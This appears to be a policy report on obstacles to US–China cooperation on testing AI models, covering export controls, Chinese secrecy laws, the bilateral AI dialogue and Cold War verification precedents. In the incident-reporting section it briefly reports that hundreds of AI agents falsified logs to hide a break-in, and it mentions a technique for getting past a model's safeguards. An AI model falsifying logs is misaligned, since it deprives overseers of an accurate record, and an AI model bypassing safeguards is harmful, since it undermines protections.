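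The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, has been on the US Entity List since March 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) accused it of acquiring American items to support China's military modernisation and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence. The academy called the decision a "mistake" (Chen, *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation*). It said that its research is public and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*).

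The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) added Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, and several of its affiliates to the Entity List two months before it added BAAI. Zhipu's staff helped write the 2026 framework for managing the risks of open-weight models, so it would be an obvious partner for work on those risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University, Fudan University and Concordia AI do not appear to be on the list. BIS can add organisations at any time, but it added none between October 2025 and the middle of 2026, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026).

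In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the same restrictions to any organisation at least 50% owned by listed ones. It then suspended this rule until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) reports that BIS has extended the suspension. If the rule returned, a spin-off of BAAI could immediately face these restrictions.

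The US Entity List restricts exports to Z.ai but does not stop Americans from using what the company publishes, so CAISI could download its GLM-5.2 model and test it. If CAISI found a way around the model's safeguards, it might need a licence to explain privately to Z.ai how to fix the problem. It would not need a licence to publish the same explanation, even though publication would also inform attackers.

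### Closed models and their weights

The evaluator can share published weights with anyone. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the framework, and the bureau completed the repeal on 19 November 2026.

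No general rule for model weights has replaced it. The developer's refusal is a more immediate obstacle, but the government can also intervene at short notice, as it did in June 2026.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To ensure compliance, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

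Fable 5 was open to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only selected customers could use it. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the Commerce Department's order restricting exports of the models as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. Its letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports of the models, "including deemed export".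 DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included looking for and dealing with security risks.

The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order made no exception for allies, so the institute's foreign staff would have lost access too. A project with Shanghai would be at least as vulnerable to such an order. The evaluator could confirm that no rule forbids giving its Shanghai partner access to a model, then find days later that a new rule does.

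### Chips and rented computing power

Most American controls on Chinese AI concern computing power. They still allow many joint tests, because each side can run the tests on its own computers.

Since 2022 the United States has blocked sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this policy for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The seller must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to users in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users in China and several other countries.

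An independent US-based laboratory free of Chinese control must also test samples of the chips before export to check whether they perform as the seller described. BIS attached no condition about how the Chinese buyer tests the AI models it trains on the chips.

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million points on the American scale of chip performance, or about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre already owns, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).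 Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train or provide models on a Chinese company's behalf.

A typical server holds eight such chips, so the limit equals more than 90 servers. Most evaluations probably need far less. But if a data centre operator will not say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Some operators may therefore decide that serving a small Chinese testing institute is not worth the paperwork.

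The rule may also face a court challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its regulations, and Congress has not passed a bill that would give BIS clearer authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) expresses doubt that existing law supports every part of the rule.

The table shows roughly where this leaves the evaluator.

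| What the evaluator provides | To an unlisted Chinese institute | To BAAI or Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers, public test code, open weights | No licence | No licence |
| Unpublished methods for a standard that will be public | No licence, except in sensitive categories | No licence, except in sensitive categories |
| Other unpublished methods and code | Licence if the subject is on the control list | Licence, usually refused |
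| Online access to a closed model | Usually no licence, but BIS can demand one | Uncertain |
| Weights of a closed model | No specific rule, but BIS can demand a licence | Licence, usually refused |
| Advanced chips | Licence; case-by-case review for the H200 | Licence, usually refused |

### Accusations of model copying

American companies have their own reason to keep Chinese testers away from closed models. They accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means sending a stronger model a large number of questions, collecting its answers and reasoning, and training another model to imitate them. This costs much less than building the same abilities from scratch.

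On 21 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones (Asia Times, 2026). Asia Times also reported that Washington may impose sanctions on Moonshot for distilling Fable. Distillation is unlikely to account for all of China's progress, which Asia Times also credits to more efficient designs, including models that activate only the parts they need for each question.

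The accusations affect testing because an evaluation can look like distillation. In both cases, an outsider sends a model thousands of difficult questions and stores the answers. Complete test logs would also contain the kind of material a distiller wants, so an American company might agree to share scores but not the logs that testers need to explain conflicting results.

### Chinese laws on secrets, data and technology

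The Shanghai institute would have to do its own legal checks. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers information about science and technology, as well as defence and diplomacy, if leaking it could harm national security or interests. Government bodies must also protect "work secrets", which are less sensitive than state secrets but could still cause harm if leaked.

The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, forbids illegally giving foreign organisations not only secrets but also other documents and data related to national security and interests, a phrase it does not define precisely. If the institute found that a Chinese model could explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, a scientist could not be certain that sending the result to an American partner was legal, even if nobody had classified it.

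The rules on data are less restrictive. Under the Data Security Law of 2021 and related rules, organisations must pass a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. But in March 2024 China's internet regulator told organisations that they need not apply for an assessment unless the authorities have informed them, or announced publicly, that their data are important. It also exempted data from academic cooperation, provided they include no personal or important data. Scores from a routine test would probably be exempt.

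Cyber tests raise a more specific problem because Chinese regulations have, since September 2021, barred people from giving details of an unpublished software flaw to any foreign organisation except the maker of the product. The rule mattered little when models could only solve practice puzzles, but the best ones now find real flaws that experts had missed. If a model discovered one in an American company's software during a joint test, the Shanghai institute could tell that company but not its own American testing partner.

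China's Export Control Law of 2020 applies when a Chinese organisation provides controlled items to a foreign one, which resembles the American idea of a deemed export. A separate catalogue restricts exports of some AI technologies, such as speech recognition interfaces and personalised recommendation, but its 2025 version had no entry for testing AI models. If the Commerce Ministry limited foreign access to China's most advanced models, as it was reportedly considering in July 2026, the institute might need permission to let the evaluator use one.

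Beijing also targets particular foreign companies. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies, which limits what the Pentagon may buy and is separate from the Entity List. In July, China placed export control and procurement restrictions on designated American companies (Arnold & Porter, *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies*, 2026).

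These laws have not stopped Chinese institutes from publishing safety tests, including Shanghai AI Laboratory's on biological risks. But publishing a report that superiors have approved is much safer for a scientist than answering an American colleague's follow-up questions. A ministry could remove much of the doubt by authorising a named institute to share specified results. The declarations both governments have endorsed contain no such authorisation.

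### The "chips for safety" bargain

Some people have considered a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips and China would promise stronger AI safety measures in return.

China has more to gain from such a trade, and its delegates went to the first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, hoping to get the controls lifted. Chen Xia, a columnist based in Shandong, named access to technology and easier export controls as the issues "China truly cares about", according to Asia Times. Chen did not expect Washington to give way on either.

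Singer argues that the United States should reject the deal now, as it did in 2024. He also thinks that managing extreme risks is in both countries' interest, and if he is right, Washington should not have to trade chips for Beijing's cooperation. Chips stay in China once delivered, but Beijing could later abandon its safety promise or keep it only on paper. Without an agreed way of testing models, American officials would struggle to tell whether China was keeping its promise.

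The H200 sales have made the bargain less attractive to both sides. Washington has already eased one control without asking for any safety commitment, and Beijing has been slow to take up the offer. The Straits Times reported that in November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the chip. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes a debate within China between AI companies that want the computing power and security officials who fear depending on American technology.

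China might still pay more for better chips or the machines that make them, but these are the items Washington is least willing to sell.

### Whether the controls help or damage cooperation

Supporters of the controls can argue that they give the United States leverage. In late 2025 the two governments agreed to a one-year trade truce, during which BIS suspended its rule on companies owned by listed organisations and China suspended controls on rare earths and critical minerals. Export controls can therefore help win concessions, but the United States has not yet used them to obtain anything on testing. It could hardly do so while refusing on principle to offer access to chips in return for cooperation on safety.

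Supporters of export controls can also argue that the controls give Americans more time to prepare. If Chinese models are some months behind, Americans can use their own models to find and repair software flaws before a comparable open-weight model is available to everyone. It is hard to know how much of the Chinese lag comes from the controls. The extra months would lead to shared testing only if somebody used them for that purpose.

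Critics reply that the controls create mistrust and push China to build separate technology. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further restrictions will only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute argues in the DigiChina forum that every control invites retaliation. Asia Times also reports that the shortage of chips pushed Chinese developers towards distillation, so the chip controls may have made closed models harder for Chinese testers to reach.

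Mistrust is probably a bigger problem for evaluation than separate technology, because each side would have to rely on tests it did not run. Even with separate technology, two institutes can give the same questions to a model running on Nvidia chips and one running on Huawei chips, and compare the answers.

The events of November 2026 partly support both sides. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the remote-access rule, and He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization said Washington needed to address the "negative factors" it had introduced, according to Global Times. Yet Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety at his meeting with Trump on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. The Treasury helped write the rule, and its secretary leads the American side of the AI talks. New controls evidently don't prevent the two presidents from talking about AI, but talking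 requires much less trust than exchanging test results.

American restrictions on models may have increased China's interest in an agreement. When Anthropic gave only selected users access to its first Mythos model in the spring of 2026, Chinese officials first suspected hype or an excuse to exclude them, according to Lee. They then began to worry that American companies would have powerful hacking tools while China's own networks remained exposed. Lee thinks this worry gives Beijing a real reason to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication. To address the same fear, Triolo would consider letting China use such models for defence, which would require Washington to relax some of its access restrictions.

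## Who would do the work, and what the official talks have produced

Even if the United States and China solved the legal problems and agreed to compare how well their models can attack computer networks, each would need people who could obtain the models, run the tests and had permission to send the results abroad. One American office can do most of the technical work, but it cannot make commitments for the government. In China, the testing skills, the power over companies and the right to negotiate belong to different organisations.

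### CAISI and its possible partners in China

CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K3 show that it has the skills to test models. But it is part of a standards agency, and it cannot make a company submit a model or delay a release. It tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. Its predecessor signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In the spring of 2026, Bessent privately recommended government reviews of future models. Silicon Valley objected, and the White House assured the industry in early May that submitting models would be strictly voluntary, according to a Los Angeles Times report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

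Other officials have stronger powers. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, used export control law to issue the order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June. Developers may well keep that power in mind when CAISI makes a request.

CAISI can speak for the United States at technical meetings, such as those of the International Network. The Commerce Department has also told it to represent American interests abroad, partly by resisting foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome. Exchanging test results with China would need approval from much more senior officials.

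The closest Chinese equivalent, at least by name, is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a group of Chinese institutions that represents China abroad on AI safety. It launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and BAAI. Some of them test models, but the association is not a regulator and does not appear to run a testing programme like CAISI's. BAAI is also on the US Entity List, which makes its membership awkward.

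Government agencies hold the power over Chinese developers. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), oversees the filings that companies must make before launch, so unlike CAISI, it can keep a service off the market. However, these filings mostly concern content risks and do not cover models still in development.

Neither CnAISDA nor the CAC normally leads talks with foreign governments. When China and Britain held an AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2025, the head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department chaired it for China. The ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four other Chinese agencies as participants, including the CAC and the ministries for technology and industry, but not CnAISDA.

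| Body | Power over developers | Testing staff | Access to unreleased models | Right to speak for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None of its own | Its own | By voluntary agreement | On technical matters |
| CnAISDA | None | Its members' | None of its own | Represents Chinese institutions, not the government |
| CAC | Can keep a public service off the market | Reviews companies' assessments | When a company files a service | Joins delegations |
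| China's Foreign Ministry | None | None | None | Yes |

If CAISI and CnAISDA signed a testing protocol, CAISI could run the tests itself but would need its superiors' permission to share the results. CnAISDA would have to ask a member institute to run them, a developer to provide any unreleased model, and at least one ministry to let the results leave the country. Beijing could simplify this by giving one institute, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, the authority to do all of it, but it does not seem to have done so.

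One advantage of the loose Chinese arrangement is that experts from CnAISDA's members can discuss methods with foreigners without binding their government, which may make them more candid. But an American official who wants a promise has to get it from someone else, and Beijing has kept changing whom it sends to the official talks.

### The Geneva talks of 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

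Yang's department manages relations with the United States and does not usually handle technical negotiations on AI. The agencies with more expertise attended in a supporting role. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* concludes that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the relationship, much as it had used climate talks. The Americans treated the AI talks as a specialised discussion of safety, misuse and security.

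The Americans arrived with high hopes that quickly faded, four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times. The Chinese delegates dismissed the danger of AI escaping control as largely theoretical. They soon turned to export controls, which Beijing regarded as another attempt to hold China back. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China.

Afterwards, the White House called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese side called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no project. They held no second round before Biden left office.

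Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the newspaper several reasons for the failure. He thinks the Chinese naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to restrict what a technology can do. They were also less convinced than the Americans that AI would soon match people at every kind of intellectual work, so loss of control seemed remote from the way China was using the technology. Sullivan thinks Xi and Wang Yi believed that the two countries had to cooperate, but expected a slow process and felt much less urgency.

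Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was so uninterested. He says that Chinese developers follow American work closely and that China has fallen behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice. If he is right, the delegates may have played down the danger partly because they did not want to discuss limits while they were behind.

Both men were on the American side, so their explanations give only one side's view. A Chinese participant could reasonably reply that the United States had asked for cooperation on risk while cutting off China's access to chips. The talks also took place six months before an American presidential election, which can't have helped, since the Chinese delegates couldn't know who would be in office to honour a deal.

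Official contact on AI continued after Geneva. That November, Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, described this as the first substantive joint statement by an American and a Chinese president on AI's risks to national security. He urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but found them uninterested.

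### How AI joined the trade talks

Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, changed minds in Washington and Beijing in the spring of 2026. Singer argued in May that it was a much better time for talks than 2024 had been, and Sullivan thought China's sense of urgency had grown.

American goals were still unclear. After the Beijing summit that month, Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", though he wanted some. Bessent, whose main concern was non-state groups, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices. By early September, the United States also wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor cyberattacks directed by AI, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026).

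The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American one. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence about AI. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that officials discussed a channel for AI concerns, and the presidents approved one later that week.

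He Yadong, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, described the meeting four days later. Most of his statement, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), concerned tariffs, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of earlier trade arrangements. The spokesman called the AI discussion the first under the trade mechanism and said that follow-up would stay within it. The ministry announces the talks and takes part in the mechanism but does not formally lead the dialogue. Vice Premier He and Bessent lead it, as the spokesman confirmed in remarks carried by the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn.

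This group is more powerful than the one in Geneva. A vice premier and a treasury secretary can take a proposal straight to their presidents, and they meet often enough to follow it up. They also have a reason to keep meeting when discussions about AI go badly, because they have much other business to discuss.

But neither leads an office that tests AI models, and the trade talks have disputes of their own. On 1 December, the Commerce Ministry attacked American limits on renting computing power abroad. It also objected to sanctions that Bessent's department had imposed on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The trade truce expires in January 2027 unless the two sides extend it. If it collapsed, the AI dialogue could lose its forum for reasons unrelated to AI.

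### What happened in November

In a prepared speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent linked the dialogue to testing more clearly than either government had before. He said he expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" that developers had not yet released. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the Shenzhen summit was supposed to move the dialogue forward.

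The statement is significant because the September agreement did not mention testing, but it is also quite weak. Bessent spoke of an expectation, and Chinese officials do not seem to have repeated it. "Best practices" could mean detailed advice on elicitation, or slides that each side has already published. He did not promise common tests or an exchange of results.

The summit came nine days later. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That plan could in principle include AI testing. When Bessent described the results on CNBC, he spoke about human control of military decisions,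 and press accounts of the interview don't mention testing models.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the US and Chinese governments had confirmed a meeting for the dialogue on 27 November and were preparing the agenda and participant lists within the trade mechanism. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting took place or published anything about an exchange on testing.

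Officials may have postponed the meeting, held it quietly or decided that their conversations in Shenzhen were enough. In September, Chinese state media reported the AI exchange within a day, so a week of silence suggests that the November round either was delayed or produced little that both sides wanted to publicise. This is weak evidence, and a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December, could quickly change the situation.

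Some experts had expected little from the start. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET thought the most realistic aim was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do about them at home. By that standard, an exchange on testing practices would be a fairly ambitious second step.

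### Whether companies have to report incidents

A government can't warn its rival about an accident it hasn't heard of. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The two sides would then have to agree on when to alert each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the alerts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel.

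Reporting duties matter for evaluation too. In the Hugging Face break-in, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If companies don't have to disclose such incidents, governments will keep testing for older problems.

Both countries have part of what Triolo describes. China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025, require most network operators to report a serious incident within four hours and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. The rules cover harm to networks, data and the services that depend on them, so an AI agent that shut down a hospital's computers would almost certainly count as an incident, but a model that deceived its developers during an internal test probably would not.

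In the United States, the main reporting duty comes from California, where many of the leading developers are based. Since January 2026, state law has required developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody. The Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified on that ground, though a separate clause on models that deceive their developers might have covered it.

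The reports go to California's emergency services office, which may pass them to the federal government but does not have to. There appears to be no equivalent national law. The federal government could therefore learn of an incident two weeks after the company did, or later, while the Chinese rules set deadlines in hours. The Chinese government, though, might not learn of a near miss that an American company would have to report.

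Reports of this kind arrive after something has gone wrong. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, argues that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and that current American policy is an obstacle to this. A duty to test would help shared evaluation more than a duty to report. But the two governments would start from very different positions, since Chinese companies must pass a content test before launch, while safety tests are voluntary for American companies.

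### The limits each side has stated

The Trump administration supports talks but not international rules. Kratsios's warning that dialogue must not become global governance was part of a wider campaign against such rules. Stan reported that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

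A shared method of measurement would not conflict with these statements, but a shared threshold might, because a threshold determines when someone must act. If the two countries agreed that developers should delay any model scoring above 50%, Kratsios could fairly object that a foreign government had gained a say over American releases. An agreement only on measurement would avoid this objection, though each side would have to decide alone what a bad score means.

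The Chinese government has different limits. It accepts the idea of global rules, preferably made through the United Nations, but objects to measures that hold back China's own industry. In Geneva, its delegates would not discuss risk for long without discussing chips. The Commerce Ministry's complaints in December suggest this has not changed.

Prominent Chinese experts have also rejected a general slowdown. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed that the two countries explore "pacing the frontier" (*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). On 30 November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published essays urging more caution in AI development. Days later, at a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory and a member of a national AI advisory committee, replied that development mattered more than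 anything else. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that scientific evidence and market conditions should set the pace, rather than appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reported both responses.

Gao and Gong were not announcing government policy, and Beijing does not appear to have officially answered the two companies. Still, Gao and Gong's views are a reasonable guide to what Beijing would resist, and they fit its long-standing complaint about being held back.

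Neither man opposed safety measures. Gong suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. Gao would restrict only systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. To apply his rule, a regulator would need tests to identify such systems, but neither China's national standard nor its filing process includes any.

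## Earlier cases of rivals measuring together

The United States has dealt with secrecy, export controls and poorly matched counterparts before. In 1988, it and the Soviet Union measured nuclear explosions together, and in the 1990s its weapons laboratories worked with China's. The American and Chinese militaries still meet under a 1998 agreement to discuss encounters at sea. Neither that agreement nor the 2015 US–China understanding on commercial cyber theft involves joint measurement.

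### The dispute over 150 kilotons

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground tests of nuclear weapons with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces the 150-kiloton limit to an argument inside the American government. The head of the arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored compliance with any of these limits, so Washington most likely chose the highest because it interfered least with American weapons.

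FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* quotes the negotiators' understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations. The United States and the Soviet Union did not ratify the treaty until 1990, but both said in 1976 that they would keep to its limit.

Each side estimated the other's yields from a distance, by recording the seismic waves that an explosion sends through the Earth. The American formula had the form

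M = A + B log q + b.

M is the measured magnitude of the waves and q is the yield in kilotons. A and B come from past explosions of known yield, and b corrects for the rock under the test site. American analysts had derived their formula largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits waves much better, so the same bomb produces a larger M there. Analysts who make b too small will overestimate the yield. The Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for a 1965 American test in Alaska with an announced yield of 80.

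In 1977 an Air Force scientific panel accepted that estimates of Soviet tests needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because it did not want to underestimate the tests. From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA, 1988) found no good evidence that the Soviet Union had cheated on the 150-kiloton limit for nuclear tests, according to the *Executive Summary* of its study. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the limit. But when analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many of those appeared to break it. Some estimates above the limit are unavoidable because random error will make about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons measure slightly higher.

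American officials described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some spoke as if this range gave the Soviets room to cheat, but a 300-kiloton test had only 1 chance in 40 of appearing to be within the 150-kiloton limit. Two such tests had 1 chance in 1,600 of both appearing to be within it, according to Lamb's *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (1988).

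Analysts could also combine different kinds of seismic wave. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z). Three methods that each have a factor of two would have a combined factor of about 1.5.

The Reagan administration preferred an American technique called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and the speed of the shortening indicates the yield. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX. OTA thought seismologists could do about as well if they calibrated their formula with Soviet explosions of known yield.

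CORRTEX also required foreigners to work at the test site. A third method, chemical analysis of the radioactive debris, was even more intrusive because it could reveal the bomb's design, so experts did not usually consider using it to monitor treaties.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In September 1987 the two governments agreed in principle on an experiment, but the United States wanted to use CORRTEX and the Soviet Union wanted to use seismic measurements. They reached a compromise by December. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that each side could measure one or two explosions of 100–150 kilotons at the other's site, in effect with either method. The American secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister signed the detailed agreement in Moscow in May 1988.

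The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. At both sites, each country measured the shock wave close to the bomb with its own equipment, as a scientist from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, explained in AAAS's *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* (1988). Seismologists also estimated the yields from far away.

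The Nevada results were slightly embarrassing for the Americans. CORRTEX measured the yield at 155–163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, according to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, whose accuracy American officials had questioned, measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The two results are compatible, since 163 is about 1.16 times 140 and CORRTEX had a claimed uncertainty factor of 1.3. American officials said the test had complied with the treaty, giving it the benefit of the doubt they had denied to Soviet tests.

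Sykes and Ekström (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used seismic data to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the explosion in Kazakhstan, very close to the measurements on site.

On the day of the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and "nonintrusive" (Reagan Library, 1988). Negotiators completed new verification rules in June 1990, the Senate gave its consent in September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. Each side could then measure shock waves on site for any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and inspect the site of any test above 35.

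The experiment kept bomb designs secret, and the US government also withheld much of the data from the public. It refused to release the Soviet yields, although a Soviet official said Moscow had suggested publishing them. The two governments could check each other, but independent scientists had to rely on their own seismic records.

Participants credited the experiment with building trust. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered personal contact with American physicists more important than the measurements, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

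Van der Vink and Paine are more critical, arguing that the Reagan and Bush administrations exaggerated the measurement problem to delay a complete ban on nuclear tests. CORRTEX works only when the host announces a test in advance, so it cannot detect a secret one. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw such limits as virtues, because discussing CORRTEX held off demands for a full ban.

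Paine worked for the NRDC, which campaigned for a ban, but the dates support part of the argument. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test seven weeks before the treaty took effect, so the Americans never applied its new rules to a Soviet test. Governments can cooperate well on measurement and still use it to put off a more important decision.

The experiment took place during a thaw in relations and faced no serious crisis. An earlier plan had fallen through during one. In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union accepted. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States tightened its controls on technology exports and decided it could not supply the equipment.

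Private scientists got further in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up three seismic stations around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviets set off chemical explosions of known size nearby to help calibrate them. By 1993 American universities and government scientists had helped build a larger network, which kept running after the Soviet Union dissolved.

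### The US–China laboratory exchange

In July 1994 the State Department asked the Department of Energy to establish scientific contacts with China on arms control. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, began working with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) describes the exchange from the point of view of its manager at Sandia. The scientists met unofficially, but officials in both countries supervised them closely. Each side contributed expertise and equipment, and the Americans sent no money to China.

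The main project was a demonstration, scheduled for July 1998 at an institute outside Beijing, of how to protect nuclear material from theft and keep track of it. The Chinese were to supply a vault-like room, real nuclear material and instruments that measure the material by its radiation without damaging it. The Americans were to supply sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and software to keep records of the material. The two teams planned the system together and drafted a glossary, much as American and Chinese AI experts did a generation later.

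The subject suited both countries because neither wanted anyone to steal nuclear material. The teams could check whether the system worked in that room without learning how much material China had elsewhere or how it built its weapons.

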